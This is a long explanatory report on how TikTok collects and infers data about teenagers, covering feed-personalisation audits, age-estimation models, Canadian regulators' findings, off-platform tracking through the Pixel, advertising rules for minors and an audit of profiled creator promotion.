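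In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) report a larger audit, run in September 2025 and January 2026 with 68 accounts active for up to 16 days. For 32 accounts set up to show interest in cooking and a contested topic, videos matching those interests quickly rose to about 70% of the feed. However, the accounts had first searched for their topics, and they watched each matching video in full, liked it and bookmarked it. The result shows how far these actions together can steer a feed, but provides little evidence about the effect of watching alone.

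The same audit shows that behaviour isn't the only influence on what TikTok recommends. In another group, eight accounts started with an interest in American politics and eight in climate change, and all also responded to any cooking videos they came across. The politics accounts received 5,117 videos about politics, while the climate accounts received six about climate change. The gap may be due to how many videos exist on each subject or how TikTok treats each one.

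### Is a like worth more than a view?

In the first academic audit to compare the actions, following a creator changed the TikTok feed most, followed by liking posts and then watching some posts for longer. For *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website in the summer of 2021. One account in each pair performed an action, such as liking certain posts, while the other scrolled through the same number of posts at the same pace. They repeated most tests about 20 times.

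Donated records seemed to confirm this order. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined the first 1,000 videos in each of 220 people's histories and estimated that TikTok had chosen 30 to 50% of them to match the person's interests. They then compared the 40 people with the most personalised feeds with the 40 with the least. The first group had liked 14% of their videos, and 30% came from accounts they followed. For the second group, the figures were 3% and 2%. The groups differed less in how much they watched. On average, the first group watched 93% of a video and the second 84%.

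This comparison favours likes and follows because of how the researchers identified personalised videos. A video counted as personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one the person had recently liked or watched to the end. Someone who likes many videos gives the method more chances to find such a match, even if the likes have no effect on the feed. People who like many videos may also differ from other users in other respects.

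*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated the earlier tests in January and February 2025, with four sessions of 250 videos for each account, and found the reverse order. Watching now had the strongest effect, then following, then liking. Watching a video for four times its length had a clear effect, but watching only part of it had little.

However, the researchers later requested the accounts' records from TikTok, which contained almost all the views but, for most accounts, none of the likes or follows. Ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gap. TikTok may therefore have ignored those actions, in which case the comparison was not a fair test of likes and follows. Mosnar and colleagues also found that using a different measure of similarity between videos could change the results completely.

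Masood and colleagues used more than 83,000 likes from their donors to test the common belief that a like immediately brings more of the same. They computed an embedding of each video's content and measured the distance between embeddings, which is smaller for more similar videos. Two gaming videos were 28 apart, and a gaming video and a concert video were about 58 apart. On average, the ten videos after a like were 4.6 further from the liked video than the ten before it, so the feed moved slightly away from the subject. When they compared 100 videos on each side, the difference shrank to 0.35.

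One possible reason is that people tend to like a video after a run of similar ones, and the run then ends. The next few clips may also have already been on the device, because TikTok loads videos in batches (about 30 at a time on the website in 2021, according to Boeker and Urman). Likes could still affect the feed later.

The studies therefore don't settle whether one like outweighs one view. For someone who only watches, the answer matters little, because views are much more common than likes. Even if a like moved the feed ten times as much as a view, at VK's ratio of 35 views per like, the views would still have 3.5 times as much total influence.

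### What posting adds

A creator usually watches videos too, so the platform has the same kind of viewing record for her as for anyone else. Posting adds other kinds of data.

| Kind of data | From someone who only watches | What posting adds |
|---|---|---|
| Face and voice | None from watching | The people in the video and the sound |
| Words | Searches, if she makes any | Captions, hashtags and comments |
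| Social ties | Accounts she follows and contacts she shares | Followers, commenters and friends who appear in the video |
| Interests | Her reaction to each clip | The subjects she chooses to film |
| Other people's reactions | None | Views, skips, likes and comments on her videos |

A teenager who doesn't post avoids sharing the information in published videos, some of which is more revealing than any single view. TikTok told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that its software checks each published video for a face and estimates the age group of the main person. A video can also show the teenager's bedroom, school uniform or friends, who may not have agreed to appear.

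Someone who only watches is still profiled. TikTok's model for sorting people into age groups for advertising relies mainly on the ages they entered and how they use the app, and doesn't use the images in their videos.

People also have less control over their viewing data than over what they post. Someone who posts one video a week makes 26 in six months and can review each one before publishing it. In the same length of time, the average VK user produced more than 4,000 viewing records, and few people would think about what each one reveals before swiping.

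Posting and watching are also connected, since most of a creator's audience doesn't post. Analysts cited by Boeker and Urman believe that the reactions of a new video's first viewers help determine how widely TikTok distributes it.

### How one person's viewing helps predict another's

The average user in VK's dataset had seen about 0.02% of the videos. For the rest, the platform has to rely on data from people with similar histories.

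Suppose 5% of all viewers finish a new clip about exam stress, but 30% of those who often watch acne clips do. The platform can recommend the exam clip to a girl who has watched plenty of acne clips and nothing about exams. If she watches it to the end, her view adds slightly to the platform's evidence for recommending it to the next person with a similar history.

One person's records add very little to these patterns, and the platform would lose almost nothing without hers. The value comes from having millions of people's records at once. This also limits what she can achieve by being careful. Even if she keeps her own history short, the platform can learn more from it by comparing it with millions of longer ones. If she deletes her account, her viewing data will still influence any model already trained on it unless the company retrains that model without it.

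### Is viewing data trivial or anonymous?

Nobody would learn much about a teenager from one 32-second view of a clip, because she may have put the phone down. For this reason, Masood and colleagues discarded views that lasted more than three times the video's length. Long viewing doesn't prove enjoyment either. De Toni and colleagues found that watch times were spread in much the same way for videos Kuaishou users had objected to as for other videos. Masood's team also used donors' histories and the content of videos to predict whether someone would watch more than 10% of a clip, and their best model was right about 70% of the time.

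Such accidents matter less in a long viewing history. One replayed acne clip may mean nothing, but forty in a month are hard to explain by chance. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners argued similarly that details that are not very sensitive on their own can become more sensitive when TikTok links them to one user and analyses them together, because they can reveal her habits, interests and activities.

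Some datasets are at least partly anonymous. Poslavsky and colleagues replaced the identities of VK's users, videos and creators with numbers and didn't publish a key. This makes it much harder for an outsider to find a particular person or learn what she watched. The dataset still includes each user's age, gender and usual region, and it keeps all of a person's views under one number. Without linking views this way, it would be of little use for research on personal recommendations.

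The live app needs the same link, and in the app it leads to an account, often one with a phone number or email address. Removing a girl's name from the viewing log would protect her if the log leaked, but the platform could still profile her because it only has to recognise her account.

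## What can a platform infer about a teenager from this data?

TikTok told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that it estimates users' interests, location, age range, gender and spending power. The videos a user watches indicate their interests, and an IP address gives a rough location. Spending power takes more guesswork, because viewing behavior doesn't directly reveal a family's income.

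TikTok's list doesn't include health, sexuality or politics, but viewing records can still contain clues to all three, and several research teams have tried to measure how reliable those clues are. The Canadian regulators learned most about how TikTok estimates age.

### Three ways of estimating age

TikTok uses three models to estimate age on its main platform.

| | Video model | Account model | Advertising model |
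|---|---|---|---|
| Whose age | The main person in a published video, who may not be the account holder | The account holder | The account holder |
| Inputs | The person's face, if the software finds one | Date of birth, profile, posted content, use of the app | Mainly the ages users entered and their use of the app |
| Age bands | 0–3, 4–15, 16–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35+ | Under 16, 16–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35+ | 13–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54, 55+ |
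| Uses | Keeping videos that show under-16s out of the For You feed; recommending videos | Keeping videos posted by under-16s out of the For You feed; recommending videos; studying the age mix of users for business strategy | Choosing adverts; letting advertisers reach an age group |

Only the video model is known to analyze faces. The account model uses posted content, but TikTok doesn't specify in its description whether that includes faces.

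The 15-year-old in the viewing log posts nothing, so the video model has no videos of hers to analyse. The other two models can still estimate her age from her birthdate and her behaviour. If both are correct, one will classify her as "under 16" and the other as "13–17".

None of the three models can distinguish a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. The video and account models put both ages in the same band. The advertising model's youngest band starts at 13, so it classifies even a 10-year-old as a teenager or an adult. The regulators' report gives no error rates for any of the models.

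### Is it biometrics if it identifies nobody?

When the video model finds a face, it passes the image to a convolutional neural network, which runs small filters over the picture to pick out visual features and estimates the person's age group and gender. TikTok trained this network on its users' publicly accessible content. According to TikTok, the software discards the details at each step and keeps only a final age-range score, which it attaches to the video, not the account.

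TikTok denies that this is biometric technology. It argues that biometric data must be capable of identifying a unique person or confirming who they are, and that its software can do neither. To support this, it cited the Canadian federal regulator's own 2011 guidance, which described biometrics as ways for machines to recognise people. It also cited the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which ties the term to unique identification, and an earlier Canadian decision about the company Cadillac Fairview.

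The regulators accepted that the software could not identify anyone, but they still called it biometric because it measures physical features and turns them into numbers. They pointed out that newer guidance had replaced the 2011 text and covers sorting people into groups as well as recognising them. They considered the Cadillac Fairview wording a description of the technology in that case, not a definition, and said they had to apply Canadian rather than European law. They also argued that a measurement can be sensitive without identifying anyone. For instance, the software may assign a teenager a gender other than the one they identify with.

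TikTok's argument was reasonable under the guidance in force at the time. But the company's definition covers only the risk of being recognized. The software is designed to sort people, and it can sort someone wrongly without identifying them.

### How harmless views can point to a sensitive trait

The regulators noted that the videos people watch can reveal information about their health, political opinions, gender identity or sexual orientation. Sometimes the link is obvious, as when someone watches many clips about living with diabetes. A platform can also infer a trait by combining many weak clues, none of which is about that trait.

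Suppose 5% of teenagers have a certain illness. The odds that any one of them has it are then 1 to 19. Suppose also that ten kinds of video, none of them about illness, are each 1.5 times as likely to appear in the history of a teenager who has it. If a girl watches all ten kinds, and each is an independent clue, the odds for her are

1.5¹⁰ ÷ 19 ≈ 3 to 1,

which is a probability of about 75%. In practice, many clues overlap. A taste for baking and a taste for cake decorating are nearly the same clue, so counting both would exaggerate the result.

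To learn which videos suggest a trait, such as an illness, a company needs some users whose trait it already knows. It can use people who mention their illness in a post or search for its treatment. The company could then look for the same viewing pattern in users who have never mentioned the illness, including those who only watch videos.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make these inferences easier for outsiders because they have already learned many such associations from their training text. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could estimate five personality traits from people's Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire scores, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation in those scores. *LLMs Can Infer Political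 Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two models could reliably identify political alignment from posts on Reddit and Debate.org, even when the discussion wasn't explicitly political.

Both studies used what people wrote. For someone who only watches, the more relevant evidence comes from viewing histories.

### What language models get from a watch history

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, asked 212 adults in India to donate their YouTube watch histories, their searches and their ChatGPT conversations. They gave each type of record separately to Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, and had it guess six traits without showing it examples from other participants.

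They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of people given a label who belong to that group, with recall, the share of the group's members that the model finds. The scores below are averages across the groups, weighted by group size.

| Trait | YouTube watch history | YouTube searches | ChatGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
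| Religion | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Education | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Income | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Age bracket | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Vote in the 2024 election | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The 0.86 score for gender is less impressive because 174 of the 212 participants were men. A program that labeled everyone a man would have scored 0.74. The model identified only about 18 of the 38 women from their watch histories. The religion score needs the same caution because about four in five people in India are Hindu, and always guessing "Hindu" would score about 0.71 on a sample with that mix.

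The model did have some success with age. It scored 0.39, while always guessing 18 to 24, the largest bracket, would have scored about 0.22. But the model failed to identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over.

Watch histories were the weakest source for every trait except religion, which Zaman and Garimella attribute to passive viewing and shared household accounts. Searches are deliberate, so they contain less noise. The researchers also found that the model's reasoning about searches relied heavily on stereotypes. It treated skin care and recipes as signs of a woman, and cricket and vehicle maintenance as signs of a man, so it could misclassify a woman who looked up motorcycles.

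These results probably understate what TikTok could do. TikTok records how many seconds a user spends on each clip and can compare that user with millions of others. Llama 3.3 is also well behind the best models of late 2026. On the other hand, the participants were all adults, and teenagers may have more similar tastes.

### What the adverts give away

What a platform shows a person can also reveal their profile. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Chen, Tag and colleagues used more than 435,000 adverts that 891 Australian adults had seen on Facebook between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers had answered a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser extension that recorded the adverts. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advert, summarised what each session suggested about the person, and combined the summaries into a profile.

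The model correctly predicted gender for 75% of users, age bracket (out of seven) for 41%, and party preference for 40%. Its income predictions were correct only 9% of the time, no better than chance.

Chen and colleagues compared these results with guesses based on national statistics, but their volunteers were not typical Australians. Always guessing the more common gender in the census was right only 36% of the time, so always guessing the other would have been right 64% of the time. The 75% result is a modest improvement on that. Random guesses weighted by national voting patterns got party preference right for 20% of volunteers. This baseline is also easy to beat, because the most popular choice nationally matched only 3% of the sample.

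For age, the model's average error was less than one bracket. An advertiser or a fraudster may not need anything more exact.

### Can viewing reveal a teenager's state of mind?

There is little direct evidence on video viewing. Choi, Pyun and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the relationship between YouTube video characteristics and a viewer’s mental health*, collected three months of YouTube history from 37 people in South Korea, whose average age was 23. The researchers used image-recognition software to estimate how violent, bright and colourful the videos were. People with higher stress or depression scores watched somewhat more violent videos, after adjusting for age and gender. Before that adjustment, the correlation between depression and violence was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the differences between people. Watching darker videos had no statistically significant link with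 stress, depression or anxiety.

Choi and colleagues suggest that viewing data could help diagnose or monitor mental health problems, but their results don't support using it to assess individuals. The sample was very small, and YouTube's records didn't show whether participants had watched a whole video or only a few seconds.

TikTok data has produced a somewhat better predictor, though for a different condition. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), Yang, Mousavi and colleagues asked TikTok users about signs of addiction, such as withdrawal and conflict with other parts of life. They classed people as "highly likely addicted" if they reported at least four of six signs or said they were addicted. This category is not a medical diagnosis. They then trained a small neural network on data donated by 107 people, using their daily viewing time, the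 length of their sessions, the gaps between sessions and the number of cheerful videos they watched.

The network correctly identified 46% of the donors who were highly likely to be addicted and 87% of the others. Overall, it classified 72% of donors correctly, while a program that labeled nobody as addicted would have classified 64% correctly. Viewing time was the most useful predictor, but it was less accurate on its own. Some people watch for hours without harm, and the records don't show what they neglect in order to watch.

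The practical meaning of such rates depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a platform ran this network on 10,000 teenagers, 1,000 of them addicted, with the same error rates.

| | Flagged as addicted | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addicted | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |
| Not addicted | 1,170 | 7,830 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,630 | 8,370 | 10,000 |

The network would classify 8,290 teenagers (83%) correctly, but 1,170 of the 1,630 it flagged (72%) would not be addicted. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are nine times as many teenagers without the addiction as with it. Even a network that accurately classified 90% of each group would flag 900 teenagers correctly and 900 wrongly.

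A company might accept that error rate if it used the result only to suggest a break. Yang and colleagues hoped their method could help people at an early stage, but warned that the false alarms might rule out practical use.

*Concurrent Associations of Gaming Time and Problematic Gaming with Depressive Symptoms* (Lee, Her and Kim, 2026) reports a similar problem with models that used information about children's and adolescents' gaming, not their video viewing. Given one young person with elevated depressive symptoms and one without, the models would rank the first higher 85 to 88% of the time. But their precision was modest, so many of the young people they flagged did not have elevated symptoms.

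Methods built for adults may also miss depression in teenagers. Adolescents may be more likely than adults to experience depression through physical symptoms and less likely to express emotions on social media, according to *Toward developing adolescent-centered machine learning methods to detect depression* (Campos-Castillo, Galinkala and colleagues, 2026). A model that looks for sad content could overlook a depressed 14-year-old who has headaches and watches comedy.

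### Labels and hidden patterns

A company may store an inference as a label, such as "13–17" or "interested in skin care". Staff can look up, correct or delete the label, or stop advertisers from using it.

A viewer's embedding can also contain the same information as a pattern in its numbers, which were (0.8, 0.1) for the girl in the earlier example. Suppose most girls on the platform have a high first number and a low second one, and most boys have the reverse. Subtracting the second number from the first would then separate many of the girls from the boys, even though nobody had recorded anyone's gender. The recommender doesn't need to do this subtraction, because it gives high scores to videos that match the girl's numbers, and many of these will be videos that other girls watch.

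A company can therefore truthfully say it keeps no label for a trait even though its feed responds to that trait. Deleting a label doesn't remove the pattern either. In 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers choose audiences by political beliefs, sexual orientation, religious practices or health causes. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that the adverts people receive vary with private traits even when the advertiser chooses neutral settings, because the system learns who responds to which adverts.

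An advertising option can also reveal a trait such as gender identity without being labelled as one. TikTok told the Canadian regulators that it prohibits advertisers from targeting people by health, sexual orientation or gender identity, and that it uses staff and automated tools to block hashtags and interests that would allow this. During their visit in 2024, the investigators found "#transgendergirl" and "#transgendersoftiktok" among the options in its advertising portal. TikTok's staff couldn't explain why, either then or when asked again.

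TikTok later confirmed that the hashtags should not have been there and removed them. It said that no Canadian campaign had used them from 2023 up to the visit, and that it had no data for earlier years. There is therefore no evidence that an advertiser in Canada targeted anyone this way, but TikTok can't rule out that it happened earlier. Its checks had missed two hashtags containing the word "transgender", and less obvious stand-ins would be harder to catch.

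### Why TikTok misses children under 13

TikTok bars children under 13, or under 14 in Quebec. During the investigation, it checked age at sign-up only by asking for a birthdate. If an underage child entered their real birthdate, TikTok refused them an account and temporarily blocked them from trying again on that device, but they could sign up by entering a false one.

TikTok removed 412,241 accounts in Canada in 2021, 506,363 in 2022 and 579,306 in 2023 because they probably belonged to children under 13. The company attributes the rise to a growing user base and better detection. These are counts of accounts, so a child who came back with a new email address may appear more than once.

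The regulators believe that many more children go undetected, but TikTok calls this speculative. According to the Canadian radio station Play 103.7, Quebec's privacy commissioner, Lise Girard, said that 17% of 6- to 12-year-olds in the province had a TikTok account, which supports the regulators' view.

Outside livestreaming, TikTok found these children in two ways. Other people, such as parents, could report an account, and software searched for phrases such as "I am in grade 3". In the last three months of 2023, reports led to 129,105 removals and the keyword search led to 25,462, about one-sixth of the total.

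Neither method works well for a child who only watches. The software has no text to search, and other users have little reason to notice the account. This is a large gap, since 73.5% of Canadian users post no videos.

On its adults-only livestreaming service, TikTok used more advanced software that analysed faces and voices to find people under 18. Employees told the regulators that the company had built its age models for particular purposes and couldn't use them directly for others. The age bands support this, since none separates under-13s from teenagers. The regulators criticised TikTok because it had apparently not considered building a suitable tool, although it had built several for its business.

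### Better age checks need more data

After the regulators' preliminary findings, TikTok agreed to introduce two new models in Canada to detect children. One analyses faces in posted videos along with behaviour, such as which videos a person watches or likes. The other analyses the text that users write, in English and French. TikTok employees acknowledged to the regulators that both would be largely ineffective for children who only watch videos, because the same videos can be popular with people of many ages.

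Zaman and Garimella's results give that explanation some independent support, because age was one of the hardest traits to guess from a watch history. However, their youngest group was aged 18 to 24, and a 9-year-old's viewing may be easier to recognise.

After the regulators asked for more, TikTok promised a third model for passive viewers by 31 March 2026. It would look for behaviour patterns like those of accounts TikTok had already identified as underage. TikTok said that, as far as it knew, no other company had done this. TikTok must give the regulators test results within six months of deploying each model.

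To find the children, such a model has to examine the behaviour of adults and older teenagers too. It also relies on the accounts of children who should not have been on the platform as examples. The regulators accepted this approach on condition that TikTok shows that it collects only what the checks require and that any loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit.

In January 2026, TikTok announced a similar system for Europe after a year-long pilot. It uses profile information, posted videos and behaviour, according to RTÉ's *TikTok to tighten age checks in Europe*. A specialist moderator reviews each flagged account and decides whether to ban it, according to a TikTok statement quoted by Social Media Today. This should prevent some mistakes, but a moderator has much less evidence when an account has no videos or comments.

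Deccan Herald (2026) reported that the UK pilot led to the removal of thousands of additional accounts. That is few compared with the roughly half a million that TikTok removes each year in Canada, which has a smaller population, but the pilot may have covered only some British users.

Someone TikTok bans by mistake has to provide more data to get the account back. In Europe, the options include a facial age estimate by the verification company Yoti, a credit-card check and government identification. A 13-year-old is unlikely to have a credit card and may not have an identity document, which leaves the face scan. TikTok said that in Canada it permanently deletes the documents and photos after deciding the appeal, and that people aged 13 or over could also ask a parent or guardian to verify them.

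## How does the data shape the advertising teenagers see?

Two kinds of advertising appear in the For You feed. A formal advert is a video that a company pays TikTok to show. Creator promotion is a video in which a creator promotes a product, for instance because a brand has paid them or they own the brand, but nobody pays TikTok to show it. TikTok chooses formal adverts through an auction and has special rules for showing them to under-18s. Creator promotion reaches viewers through the same recommender as any other video.

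### How a formal advert reaches the screen

The advertiser starts by choosing an audience. According to a 2024 guide from TikTok, advertisers could select users by age, gender, language, spending power, interests, behaviour and location, down to the zip code. They could also target people who had already dealt with their company ("retargeting") or users who resembled its existing customers (a "lookalike" audience). An advertiser can instead skip these options and ask for everyone in a country.

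When the feed has room for an advert, the adverts eligible for that user compete in an auction. TikTok ranks them by the advertiser's bid and the advert's likely relevance to the user, according to its August 2025 help page *Available bidding methods*. The exact formula is secret. Digiday's *How TikTok ranks ads* reports that ad buyers believe an advert's quality also counts.

TikTok can judge an advert's relevance by predicting what the viewer will do, much as it does for ordinary videos. Suppose a skin-care brand bids €0.50 per click and a mobile game bids €0.80, and neither targets an age group or interest. In this simplified auction, the advert that would earn TikTok more from 1,000 showings wins.

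| Viewer | Skin-care advert | Game advert |
|---|---|---|
| Girl who replays acne clips | 3% × €0.50 × 1,000 = €15 | 1% × €0.80 × 1,000 = €8 |
| Boy who finishes gaming clips | 0.5% × €0.50 × 1,000 = €2.50 | 2% × €0.80 × 1,000 = €16 |

A girl may see an advert for skin care and a boy an advert for a game, even when both companies asked to reach everyone. TikTok offers this kind of sorting as a service. If an advertiser pays per click, TikTok looks for the people most likely to click, and if the advertiser wants sales or app installations, it looks by default for people likely to buy or install.

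Advertisers can reach teenagers through their interests without targeting their age group. TikTok told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that very few requests from advertisers were aimed specifically at 13- to 17-year-olds. The regulators accepted this but pointed out that TikTok still targeted teenagers by their interests and other characteristics even when advertisers hadn't specified their age group. TikTok has since restricted this targeting in Canada.

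Viewing time can also determine whether the advertiser pays. Under one payment method, TikTok charges when someone watches an advert for at least six seconds or interacts with it sooner. The 15-year-old in the viewing log swiped the game advert away after five seconds, so the advertiser would have paid nothing, but TikTok would still have a record that the game didn't hold her attention.

### What websites and shops send back

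Advertisers use the Pixel, TikTok's tracking code for websites, to find out whether an advert led to a sale outside TikTok. According to a June 2026 description by TikTok, the Pixel collects the time of each action, the visitor's IP address, browser and device details, and button clicks. It also uses cookies, small files that help a company recognise the same browser later.

If the girl taps the skin-care advert and buys a cream, the Pixel reports the purchase to TikTok. TikTok can then credit the sale to the advert and use the purchase data to improve its predictions of who will buy such products. A sale on another company's website can therefore affect which adverts TikTok shows to her and to people like her.

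With a setting called Enhanced Data Postback, the Pixel records product names and prices, the text on buttons, and how far and how fast a visitor scrolls, in addition to purchases, as TikTok explained in April 2026. The website's owner can turn this setting off in its TikTok account, but the visitor can't.

Advertisers can also use the Events API, a direct connection between their computers and TikTok's. According to TikTok, it carries data about actions on websites, in apps and offline, so a shop could report a purchase made at the till. A tracker blocker in the customer's browser can't stop this transfer, because the data doesn't travel through the browser.

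To use these reports for a particular person, TikTok has to connect them to an account. A guide from TikTok describes the identifiers that make this connection, called "match keys", which include email addresses. The Pixel hashes an email address before sending it, which means converting it into a fixed string of characters that nobody can easily convert back. But the same address always produces the same string, so TikTok can hash its own users' addresses and look for a match. Hashing therefore hides the address from a stranger who sees the string, but TikTok can still use it to identify its own users.

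Disconnect's *What TikTok's Pixel Knows About Your Cancer, Fertility, and Mental Health Crisis* (2026) shows how sensitive the reports can be. Disconnect sells tracker-blocking software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it published its method and data for others to check. In early February 2026, its researchers clicked "Reach A Crisis Counselor" on the website of Crisis Text Line, which offers free help by text message for problems such as anxiety, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The Pixel sent TikTok the words on the button and a hashed email address.

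Crisis Text Line had not passed that address directly to TikTok. According to Disconnect, a December 2025 update let the Pixel copy data that a website prepares for Google Tag Manager, a tool for managing tracking code. To test this, the researchers added a fake purchase numbered TEST-12345 to the data meant for Google. Within seconds, the Pixel sent the number to TikTok.

TikTok told the BBC that it bars websites from sharing health data, alerts those that share inappropriate information and is clear about what the Pixel collects. It added that companies can change their settings to stop TikTok from seeing what they send Google. TikTok's own guidance advises healthcare companies against collecting email addresses automatically, but Disconnect found automatic collection switched on at every health-related site it tested. The sites may have changed since.

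The same kind of data reaches TikTok when people book ordinary medical appointments. The Markup's *How TikTok and Google ended up with information about doctors’ appointments* (2026) examined Doctoralia, a medical booking site. When visitors in Colombia or Mexico booked a psychologist or dermatologist, for example, the site sent TikTok information about the appointment. Tracking began before visitors entered a name or email address, and often included a unique number. Doctoralia promised a detailed review and said it doesn't make money from patient data.

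The Pixel also operates when a visitor has no TikTok account. Consumer Reports found that TikTok was collecting data about these visitors through its partners' websites. TikTok can therefore hold data about a teenager who has never opened the app, although she has no TikTok feed in which to see adverts.

These tests measured what data leaves a website, but it is harder to establish what happens to that data next. Blacklight, a scanner made by The Markup (2026), can detect the Pixel on a page but can't show what TikTok does with the data. Neither Disconnect nor The Markup tested for effects on the adverts that minors see.

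### TikTok's rules for under-18s

Rules that TikTok published in February 2026 limit how advertisers can target audiences that include under-18s. In the countries covered, advertisers can't select minors by gender, spending power, household income, interests or behaviour, or use customer lists and similar audience tools. They can still target by age, language, device and location, but not by zip code. The rules also bar advertisers from running campaigns to collect minors' contact details or sell to them through TikTok Shop.

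In some countries, TikTok promises not to personalise adverts for 13- to 17-year-olds using their activity on or off the platform, according to an April 2025 company page.

| Region | Limits on advertisers' choices for under-18s | Listed promise not to use activity for ages 13–17 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, UK, Switzerland | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil, Mexico, Colombia | Yes | Yes |
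| Rest of Latin America | Yes | No |
| United States | Yes, but advertisers can use search keywords | No |
| Canada | Yes | No |
| Australia | Yes for ages 16–17; no adverts to under-16s | No |

The promise restricts how TikTok uses data but doesn't stop TikTok from collecting it. It covers Mexico and Colombia, for instance, where Doctoralia was sending appointment details to TikTok. If TikTok keeps the promise, those details can't affect a 16-year-old's adverts, but TikTok may still receive them.

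The limits also apply when a campaign covers several age groups. If an advertiser targets people of all ages interested in skin care, TikTok applies the interest setting only to adults and restricts or blocks the campaign for minors.

However, the limits on how advertisers choose an audience don't rule out TikTok using personal data to predict who will click. In the United States and Canada, the girl in the auction example could still get the skin-care advert if TikTok used her acne clips to predict her response. TikTok once announced that Americans aged 13 to 15 would stop seeing adverts based on activity such as the accounts they follow and the videos they like, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Adds Transparency Tools, Updates Data Ad-Targeting Restrictions For Teens*. The 2025 list doesn't include the United States, so it isn't clear whether that restriction still applies.

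Within its own services, Google doesn't allow personalised adverts on the accounts of users under 18, according to its *Ad-serving protections for teens*.

All these rules depend on the platform having the user's correct age. The Canadian regulators welcomed TikTok's limits but noted that a teenager can still claim to be an adult, in which case the limits don't apply.

### Testing the adverts that minors get

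*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how TikTok treats minors in practice. It examines whether TikTok obeys the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which bans showing minors adverts based on profiling, and whether the ban covers the advertising that minors encounter.

The researchers ran pairs of automated accounts in Germany. One account in each pair had the birthdate of someone aged 16 or 17, and the other had that of someone aged 20 or 21. Both accounts had the same gender and interest and ran at the same time. The small age gap made generational differences in taste a less likely explanation for the results. The analysis covers three pairs, with interests in beauty, fitness and gaming.

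On the first day, each account searched for its topic, watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. For the next ten days, in December 2025, it went through the For You feed on TikTok's website for an hour a day. It treated matching videos the same way and skipped the rest.

Afterwards, an image-reading AI model examined a screenshot of each video and identified formal adverts and creator promotion. It also noted whether creator promotion carried one of TikTok's disclosure labels. Of the 7,095 videos, it classified 1,346 (19%) as advertising of some kind. Added together by age group, the counts are:

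| | Three minors | Three adults |
|---|---|---|
| All videos | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Formal adverts | 28 (1.2%) | 515 (11.0%) |
| Creator promotion with a label | 14 (0.6%) | 38 (0.8%) |
| Creator promotion without a label | 223 (9.3%) | 528 (11.2%) |

The adults saw more videos in the same time because their videos were shorter on average. The share of formal adverts in the minors' feeds was about one-ninth of that in the adults' feeds, but the share of creator promotion was nearly as high. In the beauty pair, however, the minor saw 21 formal adverts and the adult saw six.

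### How to calculate the profiling effect

To measure how closely the adverts followed an account's interest, Solarova and colleagues calculated a "profiling effect":

profiling effect = share of the account's adverts that match its interest − share of adverts on that topic seen by accounts of the same age group with other interests.

The second share is the baseline. It allows for the possibility that TikTok shows plenty of beauty adverts to everyone.

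The 16-year-old's beauty account received 148 pieces of creator promotion, and 136 of them (91.89%) were about beauty. The other two minors' accounts received 89 in total, and five of those (5.62%) were about beauty. The profiling effect is the difference between the two percentages, 86.27 percentage points.

The table gives the results for all six accounts. All the effects for creator promotion are statistically significant. An asterisk marks the significant effects for formal adverts.

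| Account | Creator promotion matching the interest | Effect, in points | Formal adverts matching the interest | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 136 of 148 | +86.27 | 1 of 21 | −23.81 |
| Beauty, adult | 154 of 240 | +60.49 | 2 of 6 | +16.43 |
| Fitness, minor | 40 of 45 | +83.68 | No adverts seen | – |
| Fitness, adult | 214 of 233 | +67.23 | 58 of 301 | +10.39* |
| Gaming, minor | 41 of 44 | +93.18 | 3 of 7 | +33.34* |
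| Gaming, adult | 82 of 93 | +87.32 | 49 of 208 | +14.44* |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiled formal adverts but that minors still get heavily profiled creator promotion. They report that profiling effects were five to eight times as large for minors' creator promotion as for adults' formal adverts.

### Is TikTok obeying the ban?

The minors were shown only 28 formal adverts, which makes it hard to conclude much about profiling. Four of them (14%) matched the minor's interest, compared with 21% for the adults. If TikTok had personalised the minors' adverts as much as the adults', about six would have matched on average, and chance alone would produce four or fewer about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore compatible both with compliance and with the level of personalisation the adults received.

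The gaming minor even showed a statistically significant positive effect, but it rests on three matching adverts out of seven. Solarova and colleagues consider these numbers too small for a reliable conclusion. This is reasonable because their significance test works best with larger samples. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the same counts, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

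The evidence is stronger that TikTok showed minors fewer formal adverts. In the fitness pair, the minor saw none and the adult saw 301. In the gaming pair, the minor saw seven and the adult saw 208. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, although the beauty accounts didn't follow the pattern.

### Targeted promotion or an ordinary feed?

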